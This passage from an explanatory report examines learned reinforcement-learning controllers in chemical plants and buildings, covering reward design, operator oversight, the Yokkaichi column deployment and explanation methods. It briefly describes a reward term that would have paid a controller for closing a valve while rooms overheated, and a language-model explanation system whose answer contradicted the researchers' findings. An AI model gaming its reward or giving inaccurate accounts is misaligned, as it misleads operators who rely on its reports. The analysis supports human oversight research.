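With γ = 0.9, the three weights give 50.1%, 50.2% and 50.4%. At the highest steam weight, changing γ from 0 to 0.9 moves the level by 3.6 points, although γ does not correspond to anything in the plant. Luo and colleagues avoided discounting in their controller and added up energy use over a fixed period, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

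Badly chosen reward terms can produce worse behaviour than an offset. Ali and colleagues considered rewarding their controller for keeping energy use below a threshold, but set that term to zero because the controller would have earned reward for a closed valve while the rooms became uncomfortable. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get people to put a number on how bad a broken limit would be. They based the reward on energy alone and handled 24 limits on plant readings separately, discarding any action that their model predicted would break one.

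In the announcement of FKDPP's formal adoption (Yokogawa, 2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on FKDPP, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. The announcement does not give the reward used at Yokkaichi, so an outsider cannot work out how that controller trades off level against steam.

### What changes for an operator used to MPC

In the two-valve MPC example, valve 2 closed because two variables were at their limits, and an operator with the right screen could have traced the move to them. A learned policy that closes a valve by half a point returns only that number. Engineers can run a simulator forward to see what the policy would do next, but that forecast comes from a separate model. Explanation methods can only reconstruct the reasons for a move afterwards.

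Some learned controllers hold more information that a screen could show. At each step, the controller that Luo and colleagues built tests 100,000 possible actions and predicts, for each one, the energy use and the readings that must stay within limits. It usually takes the action with the best score, but occasionally favours one whose effects it is uncertain about, in order to collect informative data. An operator could not find the reason for such a choice by examining the plant.

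MPC operators can also change targets and limits, and the next calculation uses the new values. A policy's priorities come from the reward used in training, so changing them usually means retraining it. AppliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an exception, in which operators can adjust the reward while the controller runs. This restores some of their influence, but the effects of changing the reward's weights are hard to foresee, as the steam example shows.

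Conditions outside the training range are a bigger problem. An MPC model can also be wrong there, but engineers can inspect its gains and limits. A learned policy keeps producing valve positions that look normal. According to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), the Japanese oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks required their refinery controller to output "this is an unknown field" when the plant left the trained range. They also aimed to limit how often the system wrongly judged conditions to be familiar, since that error would leave operators without a warning.

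Even familiar conditions differ between a simulator and a plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Engineers had calibrated the simulator until its energy totals over two days were within 6% of the measured totals.

| | Rule-based control | Learned controller |
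|---|---|---|
| Cost in simulation (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Cost on the real system | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall in simulation (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Temperature shortfall on the real system | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The real tests lasted three days and began from different conditions, so the small difference in cost means little, though the difference in temperature is harder to dismiss. The controller also behaved oddly in both settings, switching the heat store back and forth between charging and discharging and never starting one of the two engines that generate heat and power. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts, the reward weights and the discount factor. They warn that operators may be slow to accept a controller that operates so differently from the rules they know, even if it performs well.

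Retraining can also make an operator's experience out of date. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day. The hotel system retrains at 2 a.m., scores the new policy on unseen data, and can replace the old policy between two valve decisions. A term in the training keeps the new policy's actions close to the old one's, and engineers can restore the earlier version by copying a file. Operators still need to know that last night's training may have changed the temperature at which a valve opens.

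### Yokkaichi, from simulator to routine use

The most detailed public account of a learned controller in a chemical plant describes the butadiene column at Yokkaichi. It comes from ENEOS Materials, its supplier Yokogawa and trade magazines that interviewed them, so nobody independent has checked the performance figures.

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR. Rain or snow could change the outdoor temperature suddenly and upset the column. The staff had tried and failed to automate its two valves with the DCS and with advanced control, which includes MPC. According to Control Global, they chose the column because operators were still adjusting the valves about every 15 minutes, and they did not want to replace PID or advanced control where these worked well.

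Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained FKDPP on it. They then checked the policy against past operating data, including data from earlier problems, and against live data. They retrained it if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Yokogawa (2022) reports that they also asked at this stage whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions, but satisfied operators might still have been unable to predict the next one.

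For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and, if they accepted it, typed the valve positions into the DCS themselves. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in ENEOS Materials' production technology department, says this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model.

The controller then operated the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody took over manually during that time, and the column made no off-specification product. The operators' phone calls asking whether they could stop the AI came during this run, so six months of entering its recommendations had not prepared them for everything it did. This may be partly because operators who rejected a strange recommendation never saw how the column would have responded. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits but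 does not say in its announcement what the explanation consists of.

The phone calls also make the record of no takeovers harder to interpret. Operators could stop the controller, but some asked permission first. The record therefore shows that the column stayed within bounds, but it is weak evidence of how often operators wanted to intervene.

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller ran for almost another year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C over the seasons, and the feed composition changed daily. According to the company, by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems attributed to the model.

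The best-known figure, a 40% cut in steam, compares the controller with manual operation and counts only the steam that had been used to maintain the liquid level. A tired operator adjusting two valves every 15 minutes is fairly easy to improve on. The staff's failed attempts suggest that advanced control would not have done as well as the learned controller, but nobody has published a comparison of the two on this column.

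The accounts differ on whether the model was retrained. The 2023 announcement states that the same model remained usable after changes to the plant during the shutdown. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), an article by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary, reports that the model restarted without retraining. But Yokogawa's customer interview describes a new, more stable version that began running in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model still worked and the team replaced it anyway. The difference matters to operators because a new version may respond differently to a situation they have seen before.

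### The safeguards, and the job they leave

The Yokkaichi team never relied on the controller alone to prevent an accident. The staff also had rule-based limits, the DCS's alarms and interlocks, the ability to stop the controller, and a plan for responding if the AI system malfunctioned. When the team develops a new model, it keeps the current one to fall back on. Yokogawa's DCS can also work with separate emergency shutdown systems.

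Most of these protections respond to an out-of-bounds value or an operator's decision. If the waste heat went cold and the controller kept opening the heat-recovery valve, the valve could still stay within its permitted range. The level alarm would sound only after the level had risen, so catching the problem earlier would depend on an operator noticing the mismatch.

The fallback also depends on people. At many plants, PID loops still control the process when an optimiser is switched off. At Yokkaichi, no conventional controller had managed these two valves, so someone has to adjust them by hand again if the plant returns to conventional operation. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* that after the AI was introduced "the operator did not need to do anything". Over four years, that gives operators no practice at the task they must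 resume when the controller stops.

Kanokogi says that staff still need to monitor the controller from the control room, as they do with PID and MPC. Later, on 19 November 2026, Yokogawa released a version of its DCS with reinforcement-learning control as a standard function, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no person reviewed before publication. The controller previously ran on a separate station linked to the DCS. Now it can run as a block in the same hardware as the PID loops, and operators follow it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop.

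This makes the controller easier to find and to switch off. It may also make operators seem to know more about it than they do. A PID display shows the setpoint, the measurement and the valve position, which are usually enough to judge a loop that acts on one error. If a learned policy also takes in the weather, the feed and the waste heat, those three numbers leave out most of what determines its moves.

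### Advice and direct control

Companies use "autonomous" and "AI-driven" for arrangements that leave operators with very different jobs. Yokogawa's 2022 announcement distinguishes between AI that suggests targets to a person, AI that enters targets for existing automatic loops, and AI that sets the valves. When the AI suggests targets, the operator makes every decision. When the AI enters targets, the operator can still watch ordinary loops follow them, as operators could at Port Arthur in 1959. When the AI sets the valves, as at Yokkaichi, the operator has no intermediate target to check.

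Before any of these, engineers can run a controller in "shadow mode", in which it receives live measurements and computes actions that nobody carries out. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, recommends starting in a simulator, then moving to a physical test rig, shadow mode and a phased rollout to production. The German chemical company Evonik and its partner Siemens plan a similar sequence, starting in "observe/advisory modes", according to Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?*.

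Shadow mode is safe because the controller's actions aren't carried out, but this also means nobody can see their results. Ali and colleagues ran their hotel controller this way on 104 cooling units. They used a separate test, a sixty-day replay of recorded data, to judge whether it was fit to take over, and conclude that only an active trial can show whether it does better than the existing controller. Their software can promote a unit out of shadow mode after five hours if it predicts few enough violations, although the unit must also be registered as live before the software moves its valve. Five hours would give staff little chance to learn how the controller behaves. Yokkaichi's operators had six months, although a distillation column poses a much greater risk than a hotel room that gets too warm.

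In 2016, an AI system at Google's data centres began recommending cooling settings, which operators checked and entered. The operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the load over more machines, but told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Partly for that reason, the next version, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), controls the cooling directly, acting every five minutes. Advice keeps operators practised at deciding, but it requires extra work that a company hopes to save.

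### Four other deployments

The four deployments below all use direct control, though the Darmstadt controller sets targets and leaves valves and pumps to local controls. In the table, "not described" means the company's or researchers' account does not cover the point.

| Deployment | Who or what can switch it off | What operators see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Operators at any time; automatic failover if it breaks a safety constraint | Not described | Constraints set by operators, a second check on site, a deliberately narrow operating range |
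| ENEOS Corporation's Kawasaki refinery, from 2023 | Not described | The specification required a warning in unfamiliar conditions; the display is not described | Outputs kept within a safe range; separate interlocks |
| Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, 2025 | Not described | Not described | The safety functions of the existing DCS |
| Darmstadt research factory, 2026 | Automatic return to rule-based control outside temperature limits | Not described | A few preset settings per machine; a three-hour minimum run for the engines |

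The Google controller improved on past performance by 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, according to Gamble and Gao. Researchers disagree about whether it uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom work at Google or its AI company DeepMind, describe their own controller as reinforcement learning and say its core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. Whether operators can see the predictions behind each action matters more to them than the label.

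The Kawasaki refinery has two learned controllers. One has run the butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023 and adjusts nine valves (Preferred Networks, 2023). The other has run the crude distillation unit since January 2024. It monitors 24 key factors, adjusts 13 valves at once and draws on as many as 930 sensors (ENEOS, 2024). The 2021 government summary describes the design as supervised learning, in which the system learns from records to predict product properties and flows, then computes settings. ENEOS says both units run more stably and efficiently than under manual control. It does not mention in its announcements whether the "unknown field" warning is in use, which would be the most useful thing for an operator to know.

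At Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP controllers work together to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa and Aramco introduced them in three phases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial reductions of 10–15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in power, with significantly fewer manual interventions, while the companies were still evaluating the system. With several learned controllers on one unit, an operator may also have to work out which of them caused a change, and the announcement does not describe a way to do this.

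In Darmstadt, a rule-based controller takes over automatically if the temperature of a buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45–85 °C in production), and the learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. The controller that Luo and colleagues tested also returns control to the building's normal rules when it finds no safe action. Automatic handovers protect the equipment even when nobody is watching, but control can pass back and forth several times in a shift, and an operator who misses a handover will base their expectations on the wrong controller.

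The tests in those two buildings also compared the controllers more carefully than the other deployments did. The learned controller and the rule-based system from Trane, which supplied the buildings' controls, ran on alternate days, so both faced similar weather. The learned controller used about 9% less energy in one building and 13% less in the other. Those savings are smaller than Yokkaichi's 40%, but they come from a different kind of plant and were measured against an automatic controller.

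### What the plants have not reported

The published accounts of these deployments include no test of what operators understand. No one has reported asking the operators at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki or Fadhili which way a valve will move next, or having them diagnose a simulated fault while the learned controller compensates for it. Sakura's statement that the six months helped operators understand the model is a manager's impression.

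Figures on takeovers are almost as scarce. Yokkaichi reported none in the first 35 days but has not published a count for the four years since. Fadhili reported a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but gave no number. AppliedAI reports that manual control of one plant fell from 20 days to less than one, without giving the period or the reasons for the remaining interventions. Old surveys measured how often MPC controllers were switched on, but nothing comparable exists for learned controllers. Fewer interventions could mean that the controller needs less help, or that operators no longer feel able to judge it.

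The companies also haven't described any failures. Four years without a problem attributed to the model is encouraging, but that doesn't cover sensor faults, upsets elsewhere in the plant, or times when a limit or an operator stopped a bad move before it did harm. Those cases would show whether the safeguards and the people work as intended. Yokkaichi used data-logging software during the field test, so some of them may already be recorded. A useful record would give the time and plant conditions of every stop, the operator's reason, and what the controller was about to do.

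## Can a learned controller's actions be explained to operators?

When operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, they could see the valves moving but not why. Researchers have developed many ways to explain a learned controller's actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and distinguishes explanations generated after training, for a policy nobody can read, from policies that are readable by design, such as a set of rules.

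An explanation lacks fidelity if it does not match what the policy does. An explanation with high fidelity can still fail to be useful if it does not help an operator predict the controller's next move or find a fault.

### Attribution: which readings moved the valve

An attribution method takes the readings at one moment and divides the controller's action among them. A popular one, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the readings. The winnings are the difference between the valve position the policy chose and the one it would choose in a baseline state. With *n* readings, the share of reading *j* is

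$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\right]$$

*F* is the set of all readings. *f*(*S*) is the policy's output when the readings in *S* have their present values and the others have baseline values. The bracketed term is the change in output when reading *j* switches from its baseline value to its present value. The sum averages this change over every order in which the readings could switch.

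Suppose a policy for the butadiene column sets the steam valve from only two readings, the level and the waste heat temperature. In the baseline they are 50% and 80 °C. Now they are 54% and 60 °C, and the policy has opened the valve to 56%. An engineer runs the policy on all four combinations:

| Level | Waste heat | Steam valve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 °C | 30% |
| 54% | 80 °C | 38% |
| 50% | 60 °C | 40% |
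| 54% | 60 °C | 56% |

The level adds 8 points if it switches first (38 − 30) and 16 if it switches second (56 − 40), so its Shapley value is the average, 12. The waste heat adds 10 points if it switches first and 18 if it switches second, so its value is 14. The two values add up to the whole difference of 26 points.

An operator might read that the steam valve is 26 points above normal, 14 because the waste heat is cool and 12 because the level is high. This gives the operator a temperature to check, but it doesn't show whether the move is right, because a thermometer stuck at 60 °C would produce the same numbers.

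The result also depends on the baseline. If engineers use a winter baseline of 50% and 60 °C, the valve's normal position is 40%. The level then accounts for all 16 points of the difference and the waste heat for none. Both explanations are correct, but they would lead an operator to look for different causes.

The number of combinations doubles with each added reading. The 24 factors that one Kawasaki controller monitors have almost 17 million combinations, so software estimates the values from a sample of them. It usually also replaces the single baseline with a set of background states. The resulting combinations can include readings that never occur together in the plant, and the policy's response to those impossible states then affects the explanation.

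*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers check fidelity by removing the inputs identified as important in an explanation and measuring how much the controller's performance drops. For the column, an engineer could hold the waste heat reading at 80 °C in the simulator. If control hardly worsened, the explanation would probably be wrong about that reading's importance.

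### Explaining a compressor controller

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains a controller for the compressed air supply of a tool factory. Two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, feed about 5 m³ of storage. The controller sets the compressors' output based on the pressure, each compressor's present output, and forecasts of demand for up to the next 25 seconds.

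The team trained the policy on a simulator based on factory measurements and ran it against recorded demand. On one representative day, the policy stayed below the 8 bar limit and used about 4% less energy than the installed controller would have, because it kept the average pressure lower.

In the simplest of its three checks, the team fixed the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand step by step, and plotted the policy's output. With one compressor, output rose smoothly with demand, but with three it jumped wherever the policy started another. An operator could use such a curve to learn at what demand the next compressor starts, though only for the conditions the team held fixed.

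The second check measured how much a tiny change in each reading altered the controller's output, averaged over 800 random states. The third used SHAP on 120 states. In both, pressure mattered most, usually followed by the nearest demand forecast. In one setup, however, SHAP ranked a compressor's current output above that forecast, while the second check ranked it below. The methods measure different things, so both rankings can be correct, but an operator who saw only one would not know that the order depends on the method.

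The team charted how much each reading contributed to single decisions. At the maximum pressure, for example, the pressure reading strongly lowered the output, as it should. Other results were harder to interpret. The fixed-speed compressor tended to lower the total when it was already off, which Bezold and colleagues found counterintuitive and could explain only tentatively. An operator on shift would have less time to interpret such a result.

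The SHAP values also explain the sum of all the compressors' outputs. If the policy turns one compressor up and another down by the same amount, the sum does not change, so the chart cannot explain the adjustment, though operators might well want to know the reason for it.

The team also applied SHAP to a policy trained for only five rounds. The chart now showed one compressor's output as the most important reading, ahead of pressure. Someone who knows compressed air systems could see that this was implausible, but the chart gave no other sign that the policy was inadequate.

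Bezold and colleagues conclude that the policy is physically plausible and suitable for real-world deployment. One day of results and randomly sampled states are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the study did not test whether the explanations help anyone.

### Counterfactuals: what another action would have done

Operators often have an alternative in mind, such as leaving the valve alone, and a counterfactual explanation compares it with the controller's choice. The software copies the plant's present state into a simulator, applies the operator's action for a set time, returns control to the controller and plots both predicted outcomes. The operator might see that the level returns to 50% with the controller's move but climbs to the alarm limit if the valve is left alone.

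Another kind of explanation, used in *RACCER*, changes the situation instead of the action, for example: "If the waste heat had been above 75 °C, the steam valve would have stayed where it was." This shows the operator where the controller's behaviour switches.

A simulated future is only as accurate as the simulator, which is often the same one used to train the policy. Suppose the waste heat is always hot in that simulator. When the real stream goes cold, the policy still opens the heat-recovery valve if the level is high, and the simulator still predicts that this will lower the level. The counterfactual then makes the mistake look correct, because it relies on the same false assumption as the policy.

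### Splitting the expected reward

A policy picks the action with the highest expected reward, but that single number hides what it gives up. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, split it by objective *k* and by time *t*:

$$Q=Q_1+Q_2+\dots+Q_K,\qquad Q_k=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\overline{r}_k(t)$$

*Q*ₖ is the part that comes from objective *k*, and the barred *r*ₖ(*t*) is the reward expected for that objective after *t* steps. Someone first has to rewrite the reward formula to return each objective's reward separately. A simulator then runs forward from the action and records these rewards over time.

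The column's earlier reward formula had one term for the level and one for steam. With a steam weight of 4, a level of 54% and a controller that looks one period ahead, the parts are:

| Valve move | Level part | Steam part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16 | 0 | −16 |
| Opens 2 points | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| Opens 4 points | 0 | −16 | −16 |

The controller opens the valve by two points and leaves the level at 52%. An operator who wonders why it stops there can see that opening it two more points would gain 4 on the level but lose 8 on steam. Neither attribution nor the simulated trends would show this trade-off directly.

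However, the units are penalties that engineers chose, so an operator cannot convert them into tonnes of steam or a margin of safety. The table also covers only what is in the reward, so it cannot show that a move harms product purity if the reward leaves purity out.

### Asking questions in plain language

An operator would have to know which of these analyses to ask for. TalkToAgent instead uses five language models with different roles. One chooses the analysis that fits the question and fills in the times and values. Others write any code the analysis needs, check it and suggest repairs. The last describes the resulting charts in words.

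Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulated plant with four tanks and two pumps. A learned controller keeps the two lower tanks at their set levels. Each pump affects several tanks, so correcting one level disturbs the other. The team wrote 90 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the right analysis for 97.5% of them when its instructions included a few examples, and for 96.6% without examples. The smallest model scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. These figures measure whether the system chose the right analysis, not whether its answer was correct.

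The system also accepts vague requests, such as a "more conservative" controller. It then smooths the controller's original moves *b* with the formula

$$a_t=a_{t-1}+\alpha\,(b_t-a_{t-1})$$

With α = 0.3, if the controller raised a pump from 4 to 6 volts and held it there, the conservative version would go to 4.6 volts and then 5.02. But a cautious controller would also react to the levels that its slower moves produced. The formula only smooths moves the original controller chose for different levels, so it doesn't show the operator exactly what a cautious controller would do.

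A language model writes a new control program for requests such as replacing the policy with an on-off controller. The team tried ten such requests, seven times each, with up to ten attempts per request. Adding the model that suggests repairs greatly reduced the number of attempts and failures. Some programs ran but followed the wrong rule, for instance by not always setting a pump to its maximum when a tank was low. The checking model caught these, but it is also a language model, so any wrong rule it missed could have been counted as a success.

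The wording of the answers can mislead as well. When asked what the controller was trying to achieve "in the long run", the system answered that it would first correct tank 2 and then balance both tanks. The controller's discount factor is 0.9 per 20-second step, so a reward ten minutes ahead counts for about 4% of its value. An operator could easily take "the long run" to mean the rest of the shift.

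Another question was whether the opposite pump moves would stop tank 1's level from first going the wrong way. Kim and colleagues report in their discussion that these moves immediately relieved the problem in tank 1 but worsened it in tank 2. The system's printed answer is that they amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. In both accounts overall control got worse, but an operator who asked about tank 1 would have received an answer that contradicts the discussion. The team also found an error in its SHAP software and corrected some of the values, but the explanations had been just as fluent before the correction.

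### Copying the policy into a decision tree

The methods described so far explain one action at a time. Engineers can instead copy the whole policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. An operator might read: "Is the level above 52%? Yes. Is the waste heat below 70 °C? Yes. Set the steam valve to 55%."

To make the copy, engineers run the policy in a simulator, record the readings it receives and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to these records. They then let the tree control the simulator and record what the original policy would have done in each state the tree reaches. They add these records to the first set and fit the tree again, because the tree's small errors take the plant into states that the original policy never visited. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues,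 2025) found that this worked better than fitting the tree only to the original policy's own records.

The usual measure of fidelity is how often the copy and the policy choose the same action. As with people's predictions, a high average can hide errors in the few moments that matter most, such as the hour when the waste heat goes cold. In *xSRL* (2024), an explanation's agreement with one learned agent fell to 42.8% when the researchers deliberately disturbed the agent. High agreement is also easy to achieve when a policy hardly varies its actions. In *ReShap* (2026), one type of agent repeated a single action throughout its recordings of two video games, so a copy that always chose that action would have matched it perfectly.

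A copy can also perform as well as the original while acting differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) took a neural network that balances a pole on a cart and copied it into a decision tree with at most seven questions per decision. Both kept the pole up in all 50 tests. But the network pushed the cart smoothly, while the tree rapidly switched the force back and forth. An operator who used the tree to predict the network's next push would often be wrong, and a valve switched back and forth that rapidly would wear out quickly.

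Even a decision tree that asks only seven yes-or-no questions per decision can have up to 128 endpoints. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes such trees step by step and measures the reward after each cut, so engineers can see how much performance is lost by shortening the tree.

### Building the controller from readable parts

Engineers can also restrict a policy to a readable form before training starts. Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, searched for short formulas that balance a pole on a cart. One was

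$$\text{force}=6.98\,\theta+2\,\dot\theta+\rho+0.94\,\dot\rho$$

where θ is the pole's angle, ρ is the cart's position, and a dot marks the speed at which each changes. The further the pole leans, the harder the controller pushes.

For a physical cart, the search produced a formula that divides an earlier angle by the sum of 0.65 and an earlier angular speed. The formula balanced the pole, but this term grows without bound as that speed approaches −0.65. Few people could work out the resulting push in their heads. Still, an engineer who reads the formula can spot the danger and add a limit, which would be much harder with a neural network.

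In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) kept two PID loops on a simulated reactor and trained a neural network to retune them at every step. An operator would see the familiar setpoint, error and tuning constants, and could work out the current control action from them. But the network may change the constants at the next step, and it outputs them without an explanation.

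The familiar form did not prevent a failure outside the training range either. The reactor turns a raw material into a product, and at high temperatures a second reaction consumes that product. When the team set the target concentration near the maximum, the loop needed much gentler tuning, but the network kept the tuning strong and the reactor became unstable. After training that included this region, the network used gentler tuning and control was stable again.

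Operators of batch reactors already follow written recipes. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) had a neural network choose the settings in such a recipe. Their recipe for a simulated polymerisation has three phases and 14 settings. In the first phase, for example, the network chooses how fast the feed increases, what temperature the control loops hold, and the mass the reactor's contents must reach before the phase ends. The operator can therefore read what the controller will do until the end of the phase, but not why the network chose a particular temperature.

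### What readability costs

The main argument for readable controllers is that an explanation added afterwards is a separate account of the policy, and an operator cannot tell when the two differ. They are most likely to differ in unusual conditions, when the operator most needs the explanation. If a readable copy of the policy always agreed with it, the company could run the copy instead. A fully readable controller shows operators the same rules it uses to move the valve.

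The usual reply is that a readable form limits what the controller can learn, and so gives up some of the savings that justified it. Three of the simulated comparisons do not show such a loss:

| Task and measure | Readable or partly readable controller | Neural network acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: penalty, lower is better (Hein and colleagues) | 2.69 to 2.80 | 2.83 |
| Reactor: reward, closer to zero is better (Bloor and colleagues) | −1.33 | −2.08 |
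| Polymerisation: share of states that broke a limit (Brandner and Lucia) | 0% | 1.54% |

The readable controllers also did better than conventional ones. A hand-tuned PID controller scored 3.04 on the pole, and one with fixed tuning scored −1.77 on the reactor. The learned recipes finished a batch more than an hour faster than a manually tuned recipe.

Part of the advantage comes from how hard the direct networks were to train. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 of them for the polymerisation. Only 58 completed all the test batches, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5% of states. A better-trained network might have performed best. The second and third rows compare controllers that still contain a neural network, so they provide little evidence of how much performance would be lost by making a controller fully readable.

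Kohler and colleagues measured the loss in performance more broadly by making about 40,000 small copies of trained networks, including trees, linear formulas and much smaller networks. On simple control tasks, the copies almost always matched the originals. On simulated robots and video games, they performed worse than the originals on average. No copy solved a game with 180 inputs, but some fairly readable copies solved one with 20. The number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be.

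By that measure, a readable policy is promising for a column with two valves and a handful of readings, but a poor fit for a refinery unit with hundreds of sensors unless engineers first narrow down the inputs. Nobody has measured the loss on an operating plant. Kohler and colleagues also judged readability by a policy's speed and memory use, without asking people to read one.

### Whether explanations help people

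Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should test whether an explanation changes what people do, for instance when they look for faults or work alongside the agent. The few studies that come close to such a test, including *RACCER*, use games or abstract puzzles.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. Because the round with explanations came second, any improvement could be partly due to practice. The study also examines whether invented details in an explanation make predictions worse, which matters for a system like TalkToAgent.

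*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has the task closest to fault diagnosis. In an online survey, people without AI expertise tried to identify why an agent had failed at a task that involved gathering ingredients and using devices to complete a recipe. *ReShap* gave people a decision tree and four sets of readings, and recorded their answers, the time they took and their trust. The readings had names like "Feature 2", so the study tested whether people can follow a tree rather than whether they understand a process.

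None of these studies was designed for plant operators, and those on compressors, tanks and reactors tested no people, so the results may not apply to operators. An operator knows the process and might reject an implausible explanation that a survey participant would accept, but might also leave a faulty controller on because its explanation sounds reasonable.

An explanation could mislead operators even if it were perfectly faithful to the controller. When the column's waste-heat source goes cold and the level rises, an accurate attribution chart would show that the heat-recovery valve opened because the level was high. The controller normally opens the valve for that reason, so the chart would reassure the operator even though the action is now wrong. Researchers could test for this by staging the fault in a simulator and comparing how soon operators intervene with and without the chart.

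## Which displays and AI aids have been shown to help operators?

The studies of explanations for learned controllers mostly used games or tested no people. Researchers have tested displays and advice systems more realistically, in simulated control rooms and sometimes with licensed crews. In most of these experiments, people ran the plant themselves or supervised automation that followed written rules, so applying the results to a learned controller requires some idea of why a display or aid worked.

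### Drawing the plant's physics

A conventional screen shows each reading beside a picture of the equipment, and operators have to know how the readings should relate to one another. In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed drawing those relations on the screen. In their method, ecological interface design, engineers list the plant's functions and the physical laws that govern them, such as conservation of mass and energy. They then draw each law as a shape that changes visibly when the readings depart from it.

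The method rests on Rasmussen's distinction between three ways of working: reacting to a familiar signal without thinking, applying a known rule, and reasoning from how the plant works. Only reasoning helps with a fault that nobody foresaw. Designers who start from a list of tasks, as Nimmo recommends, display what operators need for those tasks, but mass and energy balances also hold in situations the list omits.

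In the leaking tank described earlier, the controller kept the level steady by opening the inlet valve. An ecological display of that tank shows the flow in as a horizontal bar and the flow out as a second bar below it. A line joins the ends of the two bars. If the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. If more liquid enters than leaves, the line leans and the level should rise.

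| Hours since the leak began | Flow in (m³/h) | Flow out to the plant (m³/h) | Expected change in contents (m³/h) | Measured change (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | +10 | 0 |
| 3 | 130 | 100 | +30 | 0 |
| 7 | 160 | 100 | +60 | −10 |

After an hour the line leans, but the level is not rising. Either liquid is leaving by another route or an instrument is wrong. If the plant were using more liquid, both bars would grow and the line would stay vertical. By this time the tank has lost 5 m³; it will have lost 320 m³ when the low-level alarm sounds. If each flowmeter may be off by 2%, the two flows can appear to differ by about 4 m³/h without a leak, so the display could reveal this leak after about 25 minutes.

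An energy balance would expose the fault that misled the column's controller, in which the waste heat went cold and the controller kept opening the heat-recovery valve. The heat that a stream delivers is

$$Q=\dot m\,c\,(T_{in}-T_{out})$$

where *ṁ* is its mass flow, *c* its heat capacity, and the temperatures are those at which it enters and leaves the column's heater. For water, *c* is 4.2 kJ per kilogram and degree. A flow of 20 kg/s that enters at 80 °C and leaves at 60 °C delivers 1,680 kW. If it enters at 60 °C, it delivers nothing, however far the valve opens. An operator with a bar for *Q* beside the valve position would see the valve opening and no heat arriving.

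The operator can notice this without knowing anything about the policy, and the balance still holds after engineers retrain the policy. These are good reasons to expect balance displays to work with learned controllers. But these displays depend on instruments, and no instrument measured the methomyl entering the treater at Institute, so a balance display could not have shown it.

### Tests of ecological displays

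*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reports that many laboratory studies have found that people perform better with ecological displays. Two earlier studies on power plants used university students, and neither fully tested the method against conventional displays.

In *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, Jamieson (2007) tested the method with professional operators, who monitored a simulated petrochemical process, diagnosed faults and responded to them. One of the new displays was based only on an analysis of the plant's physics, and another added information about the operators' tasks. Operators using an ecological display finished their trials faster. Lau and colleagues consider the results consistent with many of the laboratory findings.

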